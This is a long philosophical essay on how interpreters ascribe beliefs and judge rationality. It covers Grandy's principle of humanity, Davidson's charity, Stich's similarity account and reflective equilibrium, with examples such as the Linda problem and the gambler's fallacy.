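An interpreter who follows Grandy can therefore expect people to get the Linda problem wrong. She may still find evidence that someone understood "probable" in an unusual way. But unlike an interpreter who always tries to make people as coherent as possible, she has no reason to look for an unusual meaning just because it would make his answer correct.

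The principle can even count against an interpretation for making someone *too* rational. Oscar, the safety engineer, would have been closer to perfectly rational if he had believed the equation that nobody could yet prove. But nobody could explain how he would have come to believe it, so an interpreter who follows Grandy should assume that he didn't believe it.

To apply the principle, an interpreter needs to know which errors to expect. Imagining herself in the other person's place is an unreliable guide when they find different things easy. If she sees at once that the cards to turn over are E and 4, she may expect everyone else to see it too. Experiments would show her that not everyone does. Computer systems that infer what people want from what they do also need a model of human error, and some try to learn one from examples.

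An interpreter who relies on experiments in this way doesn't make human rationality true by definition, any more than one who asks only that translations be psychologically plausible. Philosophers such as Davidson have a harder time using the principle, because they want to explain how interpretation could begin from nothing. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock objects that an interpreter can't work out what she would believe in someone's position until she knows his position, which includes the beliefs and desires she is trying to discover. Gibson replies that an interpreter can compare complete interpretations, asking whether the beliefs and desires each one gives the person fit together, and fit his surroundings, as human beliefs and desires do.

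This answers Glock, but the interpreter still has to know how human beliefs and desires fit together. Psychologists learned this by ascribing beliefs to people, so Davidson's interpreter can't take it from them without arguing in a circle. Gibson suggests that the interpreter could rely instead on whatever the concepts of belief and desire imply about how the two are related. In that case, some facts about how people think, whether well or badly, would again be true by definition. A working psychologist avoids the problem because she already has a theory of human error and interpretations of particular people, and can revise each in light of the other.

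### Whose mind is the measure?

Dennett described a family of views on which we ascribe to a creature the attitudes we think we would have in its circumstances. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, criticize a simple version, on which Smith, when he says that John believes it is raining, means roughly that John is in a state that would normally cause Smith to say "it's raining".

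Fodor and Lepore imagine that Smith's three-year-old hears him talking about the difference between analytic statements, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. The child thinks, probably correctly, that his father must have beliefs about this that the child couldn't express. But on the simple version, this thought contradicts itself, since it implies both that his father is in a state that would normally make the child say a certain thing and that there is no such state. Fodor and Lepore object that what one person can believe shouldn't depend on what another can say.

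Their objection is to a theory of what belief reports mean, so it threatens Stich, who explains such reports by resemblance to the speaker, more than Grandy. Grandy requires only that the *relations* among the father's beliefs, desires and surroundings be like the child's. The child can suppose that his father got his beliefs by reading and listening, and that they make him argue with his colleagues, without being able to say what any of those beliefs are.

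Grandy has a problem if "our own" refers to each interpreter separately. Some people who read about Linda commit the conjunction fallacy and others don't. If each interpreter used herself as the measure, interpreters with the same evidence about a stranger would disagree about whether he would commit it. Their answers could still be objective, since, as Fodor and Lepore point out, it can be a matter of fact whether John is in the sort of state that would make Smith say something. But each interpreter would be finding out whether the stranger reasons as she does, while a psychologist wants to know how he reasons.

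The problem disappears if "our own" refers to human beings in general. But then an interpreter can't apply the principle just by imagining herself in the other person's place, because she may not be typical.

### Whether humanity is only a weaker charity

The errors we find easiest to understand are often reasonable. This suggests that Grandy's principle may be a weaker version of charity under another name. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, lists it among the ways philosophers have weakened charity to answer their critics.

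Because Davidson's principle allowed for explicable mistakes, it came to look much like Grandy's. Davidson also told interpreters to tolerate more disagreement about theoretical matters than about what is evident. In Gibson's view, one remaining difference was that Davidson took his account of which errors to allow from epistemology, the study of what makes beliefs justified. His interpreter tries to avoid ascribing *unjustified* beliefs, so she can readily ascribe a false belief for which someone had good evidence. After surveying earlier principles of charity, Siantonas (2023) similarly concludes that we make the best sense of people by interpreting them as "believing well rather than believing truly".

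Paul did believe well, since he had no reason to doubt what he thought he had heard. This form of charity therefore gives the same answer about the party as the principle of humanity does.

Jackman defends a form of charity that still aims at truth but gives some beliefs more weight than others. One belief has more weight than another if the person would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them was false. In his example, a man feels drops from an air conditioner and says that it is raining. If we only counted true statements, we might conclude that "rain", as the man uses it, includes such drops. But if he learned where the drops had come from, he would presumably take back his remark rather than change his mind about what rain is. Paul, too, would presumably give up the belief that the man is a philosopher rather than the belief that he had been talking about the man beside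 him. So the party example is a good objection to a charity that merely counts truths, but not to these more careful versions.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same person when an error is common but poorly justified. In the experiment with the suicide notes, people still rated their ability partly by their scores after learning that the scores were false. An interpreter who wants people's beliefs to be justified has a reason to look for another explanation, such as that they didn't believe the debriefing. An interpreter who follows Grandy has no such reason, because psychologists have found the same effect many times.

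Someone who thinks the principle of humanity is just a weaker principle of charity might reply that even these errors are reasonable, given people's limited time and memory. But then what counts as reasonable depends on what people can manage, and we need psychology to find that out. Gibson argues that Davidson can't use such a standard, since nobody could discover people's limits without first ascribing beliefs to them. A defender of charity who uses it anyway has turned charity into something like humanity, and must wait for the experiments before saying which errors to allow.

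### How people judge the reasoning of others

Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024), in *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, tested whether people assume that others reason the way they themselves do. They believe theirs is the first experimental test of the principle of charity. In their first study, 232 people read six dialogues containing arguments that textbooks usually call fallacies, such as slippery slopes. They then read four dialogues in which a friend or enemy, either a doctor or a musician, gave an opinion about an invented medical product. Some participants rated how convinced they were of each conclusion, from 0 to 100. Others rated how convinced a character in the dialogue *should* be.

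The two groups gave almost the same answers. For the supposed fallacies, the average was 46 when people rated their own conviction and 47 when they rated the character's. For the medical product, the averages were 49 and 48.

The second study tested whether people expect the same reasoning from someone with different opinions. One hundred British participants rated the expertise and trustworthiness of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition. They also guessed how a staunch supporter of each man would rate him. On average, participants rated Sunak's trustworthiness at 24 out of 100 and guessed that his supporter would rate it at 76. They then learned that each politician had backed a hypothetical new policy and rated how appropriate the policy was likely to be, first giving their own view and then answering as the supporter would.

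Madsen and colleagues used the earlier ratings to calculate what someone who followed probability theory would conclude. The results, converted to a scale of 100, were as follows.

| Whose judgment of the policy | Calculated | Participants' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, on Sunak's policy | 47 | 51 |
| Sunak supporter | 72 | 81 |
| Participant, on Starmer's policy | 53 | 65 |
| Starmer supporter | 73 | 80 |

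The answers were higher than the calculated values in every case but followed the same pattern. Madsen and colleagues infer that people expect political supporters to start from different opinions but to reason from them in a similar way.

These results fit charity, but they fit projection equally well, since anyone who assumes that others think as she does would give the same answers. If a participant found a bad argument fairly convincing and expected others to find it convincing too, she was attributing her own error to them, as Grandy would expect. Asking how convinced a character *should* be also differs from asking how convinced he *would* be. Strengthening or weakening the supposed fallacies clearly changed the ratings for only two of the six, so participants may not have considered the arguments very carefully.

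People can be less generous to real opponents. Dorst writes in *Stranger Apologies*, a blog that defends human rationality, that people have become much more inclined to call the other political side close-minded and unintelligent. This doesn't contradict the second study, because Madsen and colleagues didn't ask participants how well they thought the supporters reasoned.

A better test would use a problem with a known answer, such as the one with the four cards. The experimenter could explain to a student who chose E and 5 why the answer is E and 4, then ask her what the next person will choose. If she predicted E and 5, she would be attributing a mistake that she knew to be a mistake and had just made herself. Without the explanation, she would think her answer was correct, so charity and projection would both lead her to expect it from other people.

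She might make different predictions about a classmate and a professor of logic. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people apply many different standards when they ascribe beliefs. Philosophers who define belief by the norms of interpretation would then have to either give up the idea that norms are part of what belief is or accept that different norms apply in different contexts. Either way, the meaning of "belief" would not include a single standard of rationality that every believer has to meet.

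## Attributing beliefs by similarity to the interpreter

Stich thinks we can explain content ascription without appealing to any standard of rationality. On his similarity account, we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with our own. He developed the account from Quine's remark that we report someone's belief by imagining ourselves in her state of mind and then saying what would come naturally to us.

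Suppose Ann says that Ben believes a storm is coming. According to Stich, she is using the words "a storm is coming" to specify an internal state of Ben's, one similar to the belief that would cause her to say those words sincerely. Ben need not speak English, or say anything at all, to be in that state.

On this account beliefs are real states that cause what people do, whereas Dennett treats them as devices for prediction. If brains turned out to have no states that work roughly as everyday psychology supposes, nobody would have beliefs. Dennett wanted to protect our view of ourselves from such discoveries. But he admitted that we would have to think again if we learned that some "people" were puppets that Martians operated by remote control. Stich replies that this discovery shouldn't matter on Dennett's account, because the puppets' behavior would be as predictable as anyone else's. It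 matters to us because we think having beliefs takes more than behaving predictably.

### Three kinds of similarity

Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, sets out the three respects in which Stich thinks we compare beliefs:

- *Causal pattern.* Two beliefs are similar if they would interact in similar ways with what their owners perceive, with their other mental states and with what they do.
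- *Surrounding beliefs.* Two beliefs are similar if the people who hold them have similar beliefs about related things.
- *Reference.* Two beliefs are similar if they are about the same things. This depends partly on a person's surroundings and on how her community uses its words.

In *Replies to Critics*, Stich returns to a case he had used to show that surrounding beliefs matter. He based it on a real woman, Mrs T., who had a degenerative brain disease, but simplified it by supposing that the disease affected only her memory. Mrs T. was born in 1880 and followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to forget things such as where she had left her knitting, and later she forgot who George Washington was. Shortly before her death, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley. She said at once, "He was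 assassinated," but she couldn't say whether assassinated people die, what death is, or whether she herself was dead.

Stich thinks we would no longer say that she believed McKinley was assassinated. When she says "McKinley", she presumably still refers to the same man. Her belief might have the same causal pattern as ours, since it would lead her to conclude that he was dead if she still believed that assassination kills people. But she has lost almost all the related beliefs that we hold.

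Mrs T. has too few beliefs left to conclude much, but she doesn't contradict herself or draw a bad conclusion, so a rule that required only good reasoning wouldn't explain why we hesitate to attribute the belief to her. Davidson could explain our hesitation, because he thinks nobody can believe there is a gun in a drawer without many true beliefs about guns and drawers. The case therefore supports Stich against the view that only rationality matters, but it doesn't favor him over Davidson.

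Reference matters in an example that Fodor and Lepore borrow from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" isn't H₂O. Your double there says, "Water is wet." According to the usual account, his belief is about the other liquid, and you can't have that belief because you have never encountered that liquid. Fodor and Lepore object that if we could ascribe only beliefs that we could express ourselves, you couldn't even say that your double had a belief here. Someone who accepts Stich's account could answer that your double's belief resembles yours in its causal pattern and in the beliefs around it, but not in its reference. Saying "He believes that water is wet" is good enough for predicting that he will dry himself after a swim, but it would mislead a chemist about which liquid he meant.

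How similar two beliefs have to be therefore depends on why we want to know. Stich uses this to answer another of Dennett's examples. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, and Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot. Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their experiences and interests are so different that Dennett doubted they could share a single internal state. Stich agrees that they don't, but he thinks their states only need to be similar enough for the purpose of the conversation.

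### Why blatant contradictions puzzle us

Suppose a man says that it is raining and that it isn't raining, and doesn't seem to be joking. Ann tries to imagine having a belief that would make her say this sincerely. She can't, because whatever would convince her that it was raining would stop her from saying that it wasn't. She therefore has nothing to compare his state with, and suspects that she has misunderstood him. Quine described this reaction, and Stich explains it by our inability to imagine making such an error ourselves, without mentioning what the man *ought* to believe.

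Stich says that very irrational people puzzle us because we take ourselves to be roughly rational and they seem so unlike us. Familiar mistakes don't puzzle us in this way, because we know what it is like to make them.

Dennett compared building a permitted amount of error into a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. The similarity account doesn't need such a limit because similarity comes in degrees, just as a portrait can be a better or worse likeness without a rule about how many features the painter may get wrong.

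Stich also doubts that we have a clear idea of what anyone ought to believe. Ought Descartes to have believed his own theory that whirling matter carries the planets around? If an insect flies past a frog, ought the frog to believe that an insect is there, that food is there, or only that something tasty will land in its mouth if it flicks its tongue? The similarity account doesn't settle which description of the frog is right either, but it explains why the choice is hard, since none of these sentences expresses a belief of ours that is much like the frog's.

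A creature that reasons much *better* than we do is a harder case than Ludwig's increasingly incoherent creatures, because it differs from us without being less rational. Imagine a visitor who immediately sees everything that follows from her beliefs. If she accepts the axioms of arithmetic, she already knows whether they imply Goldbach's conjecture. She reasons very differently from us, so the similarity account suggests that we should hesitate to say that she believes the axioms. But most people would probably say without hesitation that she believes them and understands them better than we do.

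Stich could reply that the visitor makes all the inferences we make, and that we would accept her other inferences if someone showed us the proofs. But then we are comparing her with ourselves as we would be if we reasoned better. A defender of charity could fairly say that this is a standard of rationality after all.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

The example of a boy who gives the wrong change shows how this account differs from the principles of charity and humanity. Suppose he sells lemonade for 12 cents. A customer pays with a quarter, and he gives her 11 cents back instead of 13.

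Under a strict principle of charity, the customer should look for beliefs and desires that would make it reasonable for the boy to give her 11 cents. He might think that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the price is 14 cents. Either belief would make 11 cents the right change, but both are false, and she should also avoid ascribing false beliefs. She could do so by supposing that he kept two cents on purpose. Then his beliefs would be true, his arithmetic would be perfect, and his action would get him what he wanted. Dennett's principles don't obviously count against this interpretation, since wealth is one of the things he says evolved creatures ought to want. So strict charity favors interpreting the boy as a cheat. Davidson and Lewis avoid this result because their versions of the principle allow for mistakes that we can explain.

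Under the principle of humanity, the customer should consider what mistakes a boy of his age might make. Children often get sums wrong. Perhaps he subtracted 10 and then 2 from 25, but lost his place and subtracted 2 again. On this interpretation, he knows what a quarter is worth and wants to give her the right change, but wrongly believes that he owes her 11 cents.

The similarity account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. The customer imagines running the stand and sincerely saying, "I owe you 11 cents." The belief behind those words would make her hand over 11 cents and expect the other person to be satisfied, just as the boy does. She can also remember making mistakes like his.

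The two accounts differ more when the seller is a three-year-old boy playing shop, who hands over a few coins and says, "Eleven cents change." By the principle of humanity, the customer should expect him to be confused about money. But the similarity account also explains why the customer might hesitate to say that he *believes* he owes 11 cents, since he doesn't connect the words with prices or subtraction.

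They would also differ for a customer so good at arithmetic that she couldn't imagine getting the sum wrong. She could still follow the principle of humanity by using what she knew about children. But if we can only make sense of errors we can imagine making, she should find the boy as baffling as Otto, who saw the red light and didn't order an evacuation. That seems wrong, because adults often understand children's mistakes that they would never make themselves. Stich could say that she only has to imagine being a child again, but to do that well she would need to know how children think.

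Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied that we rely on rationality even to understand the boy's mistake. If the customer tells him he has given her too little, she expects him to look surprised, blush and hand over two more cents. She expects the surprise because she thinks he believed he had given her the right change, and the two cents because she thinks he wants to be honest. In each case she assumes that his reactions will make sense in light of his beliefs and desires. But Dennett thinks that when she tries to say exactly what the boy believed as he went wrong, she won't find a description in terms of beliefs that quite fits.

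This is a good account of how the boy would react, but it doesn't show that the customer has to assume *perfect* rationality. She can say that he believed he owed her 11 cents because he got the sum wrong, and decide on that basis to count her change next time. Dennett also predicts mistakes. Stich quotes his example of telling a chess player that her opponent will forget about her knight once she moves her queen. Dennett regarded these predictions as rough generalisations, which scientists would restate in terms of how the mind is designed if they made the generalisations rigorous. That may eventually happen, but psychologists already use the representativeness heuristic to explain mistakes on many problems, and they describe those mistakes as judgments and beliefs.

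### What the account gives up

If reports of belief depend on similarity, they are vague and vary with the context and with who is making them. Suppose a patient says she has a virus but thinks that antibiotics will kill it. A neighbor who knows equally little about viruses can report without hesitation that the patient believes she has a virus. A virologist, who has very different beliefs about viruses, may want to qualify that report.

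This doesn't have to make the patient's belief itself relative to anyone. Similarly, a shop has the same location even though whether it counts as nearby depends on who is speaking. Aydede thinks Stich made a major mistake by drawing conclusions about beliefs themselves from claims about how we *report* them, and notes that Fodor and the philosopher Michael Devitt had made similar criticisms.

The same distinction helps with Fodor and Lepore's example of a three-year-old who supposes that his father has beliefs the child couldn't express. If the words in a report only specify *which* internal state someone is in, the child can think that his father is in such states without having the words to specify which ones.

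But a psychologist may need to say which ones. As Aydede explains, Stich concluded in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* that a psychology based on everyday reports of belief would miss important generalisations. It would do badly with young children, people from unfamiliar cultures, people with perceptual or cognitive disabilities, and animals, because it could describe them only by how much they resembled the psychologist. Stich proposed that psychologists classify mental states by causal pattern instead of content.

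Aydede argues that this proposal has the same problems as the practice it was meant to replace. The mental states of a child and an adult will rarely have exactly the same causal pattern, so a psychologist who wanted to count them as the same state would have to decide how much difference to allow.

### A bias towards the familiar

The similarity account replaces a bias towards the rational with a bias towards the familiar. Stich calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after the Greek philosopher who said that man is the measure of all things. But Stich is describing how people ascribe beliefs, not recommending that they do it this way. The bias was one of his reasons for wanting to keep everyday reports of belief out of psychology.

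It also gives Stich a problem much like the one he found in Dennett. If we can ascribe beliefs only to people who are like us, no experiment could find a believer who reasons completely differently from the experimenter. Yet whether such people exist also seems to be a question of fact. Stich can reply that a psychologist could study their mental states without calling them beliefs, but then her results would not be about what anyone believes.

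The bias matters less in the experiments on the four cards and on Linda. The experimenters could easily imagine making these mistakes, and some probably had, so they could describe what the participants believed without explaining the mistakes away. On the similarity account, human rationality isn't true by definition. The account does imply that anyone whose beliefs we can report is somewhat like us, which is a problem mainly when we want to know how different people can be. An interpreter who meets someone with an unfamiliar way of reasoning may decide that he is talking nonsense, or assume that he reasons as she does, and she may have trouble discovering that she was wrong.

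### Stich's later doubts

Stich later became more cautious about what follows for psychology. He had assumed that serious psychology would gradually turn into theories of how the mind computes, which wouldn't need the everyday notion of belief. He now says this hasn't happened and sees no reason to think it will. Researchers who study errors of judgment, or how children come to understand other people's minds, constantly mention beliefs and desires, and their work is flourishing. This puzzles him, because he still thinks that everyday ascription has the features he described. We may say that Einstein, a person with brain damage and a dog all have the same belief, although their mental states differ enormously. A science that grouped such different states together ought to run into trouble.

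One possible explanation is that psychologists have quietly changed what they mean by content. Stich discusses the philosopher Frances Egan's account of theories of vision, in which the content of a state in the visual system depends on which feature of the surroundings it tracks. Mrs T.'s memory loss would hardly affect this, so a scientist could describe her visual system the same way before and after her illness. Stich doubts that researchers who study judgment or child development have also changed the meaning of "belief", but he thinks philosophers should not be confident until someone has examined those researchers' explanations more closely.

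Stich has also come to doubt his evidence for the similarity account. He had imagined cases such as Mrs T.'s and asked what "we" would say about them, but he relied on his own reactions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. He now questions whether philosophers' reactions show how ordinary people ascribe beliefs. An experimenter could describe Mrs T. at several stages of her illness to people outside philosophy. If surrounding beliefs matter as Stich thought, the more she has forgotten about presidents, murder and death, the less willing people should be to say that she believes McKinley was assassinated.

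## Whether reflective equilibrium can justify a fallacy

Psychologists who call the common answer about Linda mistaken rely on the standard picture. But someone who gave that answer could ask why she should follow probability theory instead of her own rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) offers an influential reply, but that reply may justify her rule as well.

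### Goodman's account

Goodman began with David Hume's problem of induction. Bread has nourished us in the past, so we infer that it will nourish us tomorrow, but we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's bread will poison us. Goodman thought it was hopeless to seek a guarantee, because even good inductive inferences sometimes lead from true premises to false conclusions. He asked instead what we want when we ask for a justification, and considered deduction first.

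We justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and we test the rules by the inferences they allow. Suppose a woman accepts the rule that if all As are Bs, then all Bs are As. When she notices that it leads from "all dogs are animals" to "all animals are dogs", she gives it up. In other cases she may keep the rule and give up the inference. If she accepts that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, she may take back her judgment that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

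Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he called the circle virtuous. Once a person has adjusted her rules and her particular inferences until they agree, both have all the justification they need. He thought the same of induction. On his view, our inference about bread is justified because it follows rules that fit the inductive inferences we accept.

John Rawls later named this agreement reflective equilibrium and used the method in ethics, where it has been popular ever since, according to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). Goodman didn't say what to do when we can't bring ourselves to reject an inference or change the rule it conflicts with. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, set such conflicts aside and asked what happens when a person's rules and inferences agree but are all bad.

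### Three rules that people seem to accept

A man at a roulette table keeps losing money on the same number. He keeps betting on it because he thinks each loss makes it more likely to come up next time. In a fair game, its chance is the same on every spin. This mistake is called the gambler's fallacy, and Stich and Nisbett see no reason to think he would hesitate to endorse the rule behind it if asked.

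Henry Coppée endorsed the gambler's fallacy in an 1874 logic textbook. He wrote that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chance of appearing grows until it is nearly certain. The book first appeared while Coppée was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, a position Goodman also held when he published his own book.

Coppée said that certainty draws nearer *as each throw fails*, but after 23 throws without a six, the chance of a six on the next throw is still one in six. A charitable reader might suppose he only meant that a long series of throws will almost certainly include every face. That is true (the chance of at least one six in 24 throws, for example, is about 99%), but it doesn't fit what he said about failed throws. He may have extended a rule that works for lifts, which become more likely to arrive in the next few seconds the longer someone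 has waited.

Stich and Nisbett's next example is a quiz question about families in which both parents are at the 95th percentile of height for their sex. Will their children on average be above the 95th percentile, below it or at about the same level? Most people say about the same, but the right answer is below. Parents that tall usually owe some of their height to luck that they don't pass on, so their children tend to be taller than average but closer to average than their parents. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky found that people also overlook it when they predict students' grades from IQ scores.

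The last example concerns a medical treatment. Researchers showed people figures such as these:

| | Cured | Not cured | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

Many people concluded that the treatment improved a patient's chances. Some pointed to the 581 patients who had recovered after it. Others also noticed the 83 who had not, and argued that the treatment must work because most treated patients recovered. But the recovery rate was seven in eight both for treated patients (581 of 664) and for untreated ones (287 of 328). The treatment looks effective because about twice as many people had it, so about twice as many recovered after having it. To find out whether it helped, one has to compare the two rates, and these people considered only the treated patients.

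Stich and Nisbett argue that in all three cases, people's bad inferences agree with a bad rule they accept. If Goodman is right, both the rule and the inferences are justified.

### What the experiments left to conjecture

Stich and Nisbett acknowledged that some of their cases relied heavily on anecdotes and guesses about what more careful research would find. They had good evidence that people *make* these inferences, but less evidence that people accept the rules behind them. For the gambler's fallacy, they offered Coppée and the kind of story most readers could tell about someone they know. The evidence was better for the other two fallacies. People asked by experimenters to explain their predictions gave rules that ignored regression, and people who thought the treatment worked were prepared to defend their reasoning.

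Even so, Goodman requires people to compare a rule with other inferences they accept, and they can give an experimenter a reason without doing that. The rule behind the treatment answer is that if recovery often follows something, that thing makes recovery more likely. But most people who wear socks while they have a cold get better, so someone who won't conclude that socks help cure colds has to change her rule. Stich and Nisbett don't describe any experiment that tested people's rules against examples like this, so we can't tell how many of the rules would have passed.

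In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) still thought that many people who commit the gambler's fallacy would accept it on reflection, but he called this a hunch and argued that he didn't need it. If being justified *is* being in reflective equilibrium, no one could have an unjustified rule in reflective equilibrium. But we can easily imagine someone who reflects on the gambler's fallacy and still accepts it, and few of us would say that his rule is justified.

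This argument works only against the claim that justification consists in reflective equilibrium. If reflective equilibrium is only good *evidence* that a rule is justified, an imaginary exception is no objection, just as a thermometer can be good evidence of the temperature even though it could be wrong. Stich attacked the stronger claim, and he had some reason to attribute it to Goodman, who said that the agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs.

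### Whether more reflection would help

A defender of Goodman could reply that the fallacies aren't in *stable* equilibrium, because people give them up when someone explains the mistake. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often happens. When someone accepted the gambler's fallacy, they would ask whether past throws of the dice affect future ones. When the person said no, they would ask how a number could become more likely just because it had not come up. The person usually couldn't answer, and was then quite willing to accept that the number's chance stays the same.

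However, Stich and Nisbett could lead people toward the gambler's fallacy too. They argued to a few people who rejected it that, because a fair coin produces about as many heads as tails in the long run, extra tails have to follow a long streak of heads. These people began to have doubts, and Stich and Nisbett stopped there "for obvious moral reasons". They suspected they could have converted many students, especially since the students would have been listening to professors. A person's reflection may therefore lead to different rules depending on who guides it.

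The argument about the coin has a flaw that further reflection could reveal. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then behaves normally for another 990 tosses. On average it will land heads 505 times out of 1,000, or 50.5%. The proportion approaches half without any extra tails, because the first ten tosses become a smaller share of the total. A defender of Goodman could therefore say that a rule is justified only if it would survive all the *good* arguments against it. But she would then need a way to tell which arguments are good, which reflective equilibrium was supposed to provide.

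She might instead restrict the judgments that count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls thought we should begin with considered judgments, made in circumstances suitable for careful thought. This would exclude a gambler's judgments at the end of a bad night, but presumably not the judgments Coppée made while writing a textbook.

Rawls and Norman Daniels also proposed *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules have to agree with her philosophical and psychological views as well as with her particular inferences. Some mathematicians and philosophers, for example, have rejected principles of classical logic because of their views about what we can know. Real counterexamples to this version are hard to find, because nobody knows what the man at the roulette table would believe if he had thought through his philosophical views.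 Stich replied that someone could still reach wide equilibrium with an absurd rule. He suspected that taking people's philosophical views into account would make this more likely, since many people are deeply attached to strange ones.

Hegel's acceptance of contradictions may be a real example of a fallacy that reflective equilibrium would justify. It was part of a whole philosophy, so it may have been in wide reflective equilibrium for him. But philosophers who think he was right to accept contradictions would not regard his case as an objection to the method.

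The boldest reply is that the gambler's rule is justified *for him*, since he has no higher authority to consult than his own careful reflection. Stich and Nisbett found this hard to answer because they had thought it obvious that the rule was not justified. They could only say that calling the gambler's fallacy justified was bizarre, and that nearly every philosopher they knew agreed. In 1988 Stich wrote that he had heard people defend this reply in conversation but had never seen anyone defend it in print.

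The reply is more plausible as a claim about whether the gambler is to blame than about whether his rule is good. A gambler who has examined his rule as carefully as he can may have done nothing wrong. But his number is still no more likely to come up, and when we ask whether his rule is good, we usually want to know whether it gives him reason to expect that number.

### Deferring to experts

Stich and Nisbett thought the gambler did have a higher authority, because he could ask an expert. Educated people defer to experts about the authenticity of paintings and the causes of plane crashes, and they are usually right to. It is foolish for a man to keep believing his proof after the leading mathematicians have rejected it. So perhaps a rule of inference is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the relevant experts, whether or not it is for the person using it. This gives the right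 result in all three cases, since statisticians reject all three rules.

Stich and Nisbett then criticised this proposal themselves. If "justified" meant "accepted by the experts", a rebel who called a rule justified although the experts rejected it would be contradicting himself. He may be unwise, but his claim is consistent. Stich and Nisbett therefore proposed that when a speaker calls a rule justified, she means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people *she* thinks appropriate. The rebel chooses himself, where most people would choose the recognised experts.

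As a result, Stich and Nisbett said, some disputes about reasoning have no rational solution and depend, like political disputes, on power, personal style and historical accident. The proposal also has an odd consequence that they don't discuss. When a statistician says the gambler's rule is unjustified and the rebel says it is justified, they seem to disagree. But if she is talking about statisticians and he is talking about himself, both statements could be true.

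In 1985 Stich still thought that deferring to experts made sense of what psychologists do. They compare ordinary people's reasoning with the current standards of experts, so finding that most people reason badly about statistics should be no more surprising than finding that they know little physics. He also found this somewhat hopeful, because teaching can improve rules that people have learned.

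By 1988 he had given up the idea, because a community of experts could come to accept absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman had pointed out that a group might also choose a charismatic but deranged guru as its expert, and nobody would say that the guru's followers were rational to reason as he did. We could avoid both problems by counting as experts only those who reason well, but we would already need to know what good reasoning is to pick them out.

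Coppée's textbook shows that the danger is real. A student in 1874 who wanted to consult an authority on inference might well have opened it. Other authorities could have corrected the textbook, but the student would have needed some way to decide between them. Stich later rejected the whole project of defining good reasoning by analysing our ordinary concept of justification.

### Cohen's argument that competence cannot be faulty

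L. Jonathan Cohen used reflective equilibrium to defend human rationality. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he found it puzzling that psychologists report serious errors in logic and probability among their students, yet enough of these students go on to staff the complicated institutions of a modern society. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with comments from many of his opponents, including Wason, Kahneman, Tversky, Nisbett and Stich.

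Cohen's solution resembles the way linguists study grammar. As Samuels and colleagues explain, linguists work out which rules a speaker has internalised partly from his unreflective judgments about which sentences are grammatical. It would be strange to say that all native speakers of a language had internalised the wrong grammar for it, since their judgments are the evidence for what its grammar is.

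Stich sets out Cohen's argument in roughly these steps:

1. A theory of how people *ought* to reason has to be based on their intuitions about particular inferences. Cohen means their immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that an inference is right or wrong.
2. Logicians look for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions. They can ignore scattered exceptions, as physicists do with the ideal gas laws.
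3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning *competence* has to use the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way.
4. She will therefore arrive at the same principles as the logicians. If people had a different competence, they would also have different intuitions, and the logicians would have to revise their norms.

On Cohen's argument, every mistake is a failure of performance, not of competence. The argument doesn't need the principle of charity or any claim about what "belief" means. Human competence would be rational whatever the experiments found, because of the way we establish what counts as rational.

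Stich replied that people may differ in their reasoning competence, just as they differ in their grammars. Cohen seems to assume that everyone has the same reasoning competence, and Stich found no support for this in Cohen's work except a brief suggestion that the competence may be innate. Whether people's competences differ is a question for research.

If people's competences do differ, Cohen's method will produce several sets of norms, and he has to say which one is correct. Linguists don't face this problem, because nobody asks whether French or Korean is the correct language. Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person. Stich objects that if someone's competence leads him to make a stupid inference, the inference is still stupid, and so is his competence, at least in that respect.

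Cohen could instead say that the majority's competence sets the norms. But there may be no majority, only many different competences, each held by a small share of people. And most people probably ignore regression to the mean, in which case Stich concludes that they reason badly about it.

This last point doesn't depend on people having different competences. Suppose everyone shared one competence, and it led us to expect very tall parents to have equally tall children. We could still measure the children, find we were wrong, and learn to make better predictions, even if our untutored intuitions still favoured the old ones. Cohen would have to say either that ignoring regression was the right way to reason or that the mistake had never been part of our competence. The first is hard to accept. The second would need evidence that something such as fatigue or forgetfulness had interfered, and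 people can get the question about tall parents wrong even when they are alert.

Evidence of that kind is hard for either side to obtain. Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, agreed with Cohen that it is hard to show that people are reasoning fallaciously, because they may have misunderstood the question or added their own assumptions, and that it is often difficult to tell which parts of a person's performance come from her competence. So the experiments don't prove that competence is faulty, but Cohen can't use this difficulty to show that it *must* be sound.

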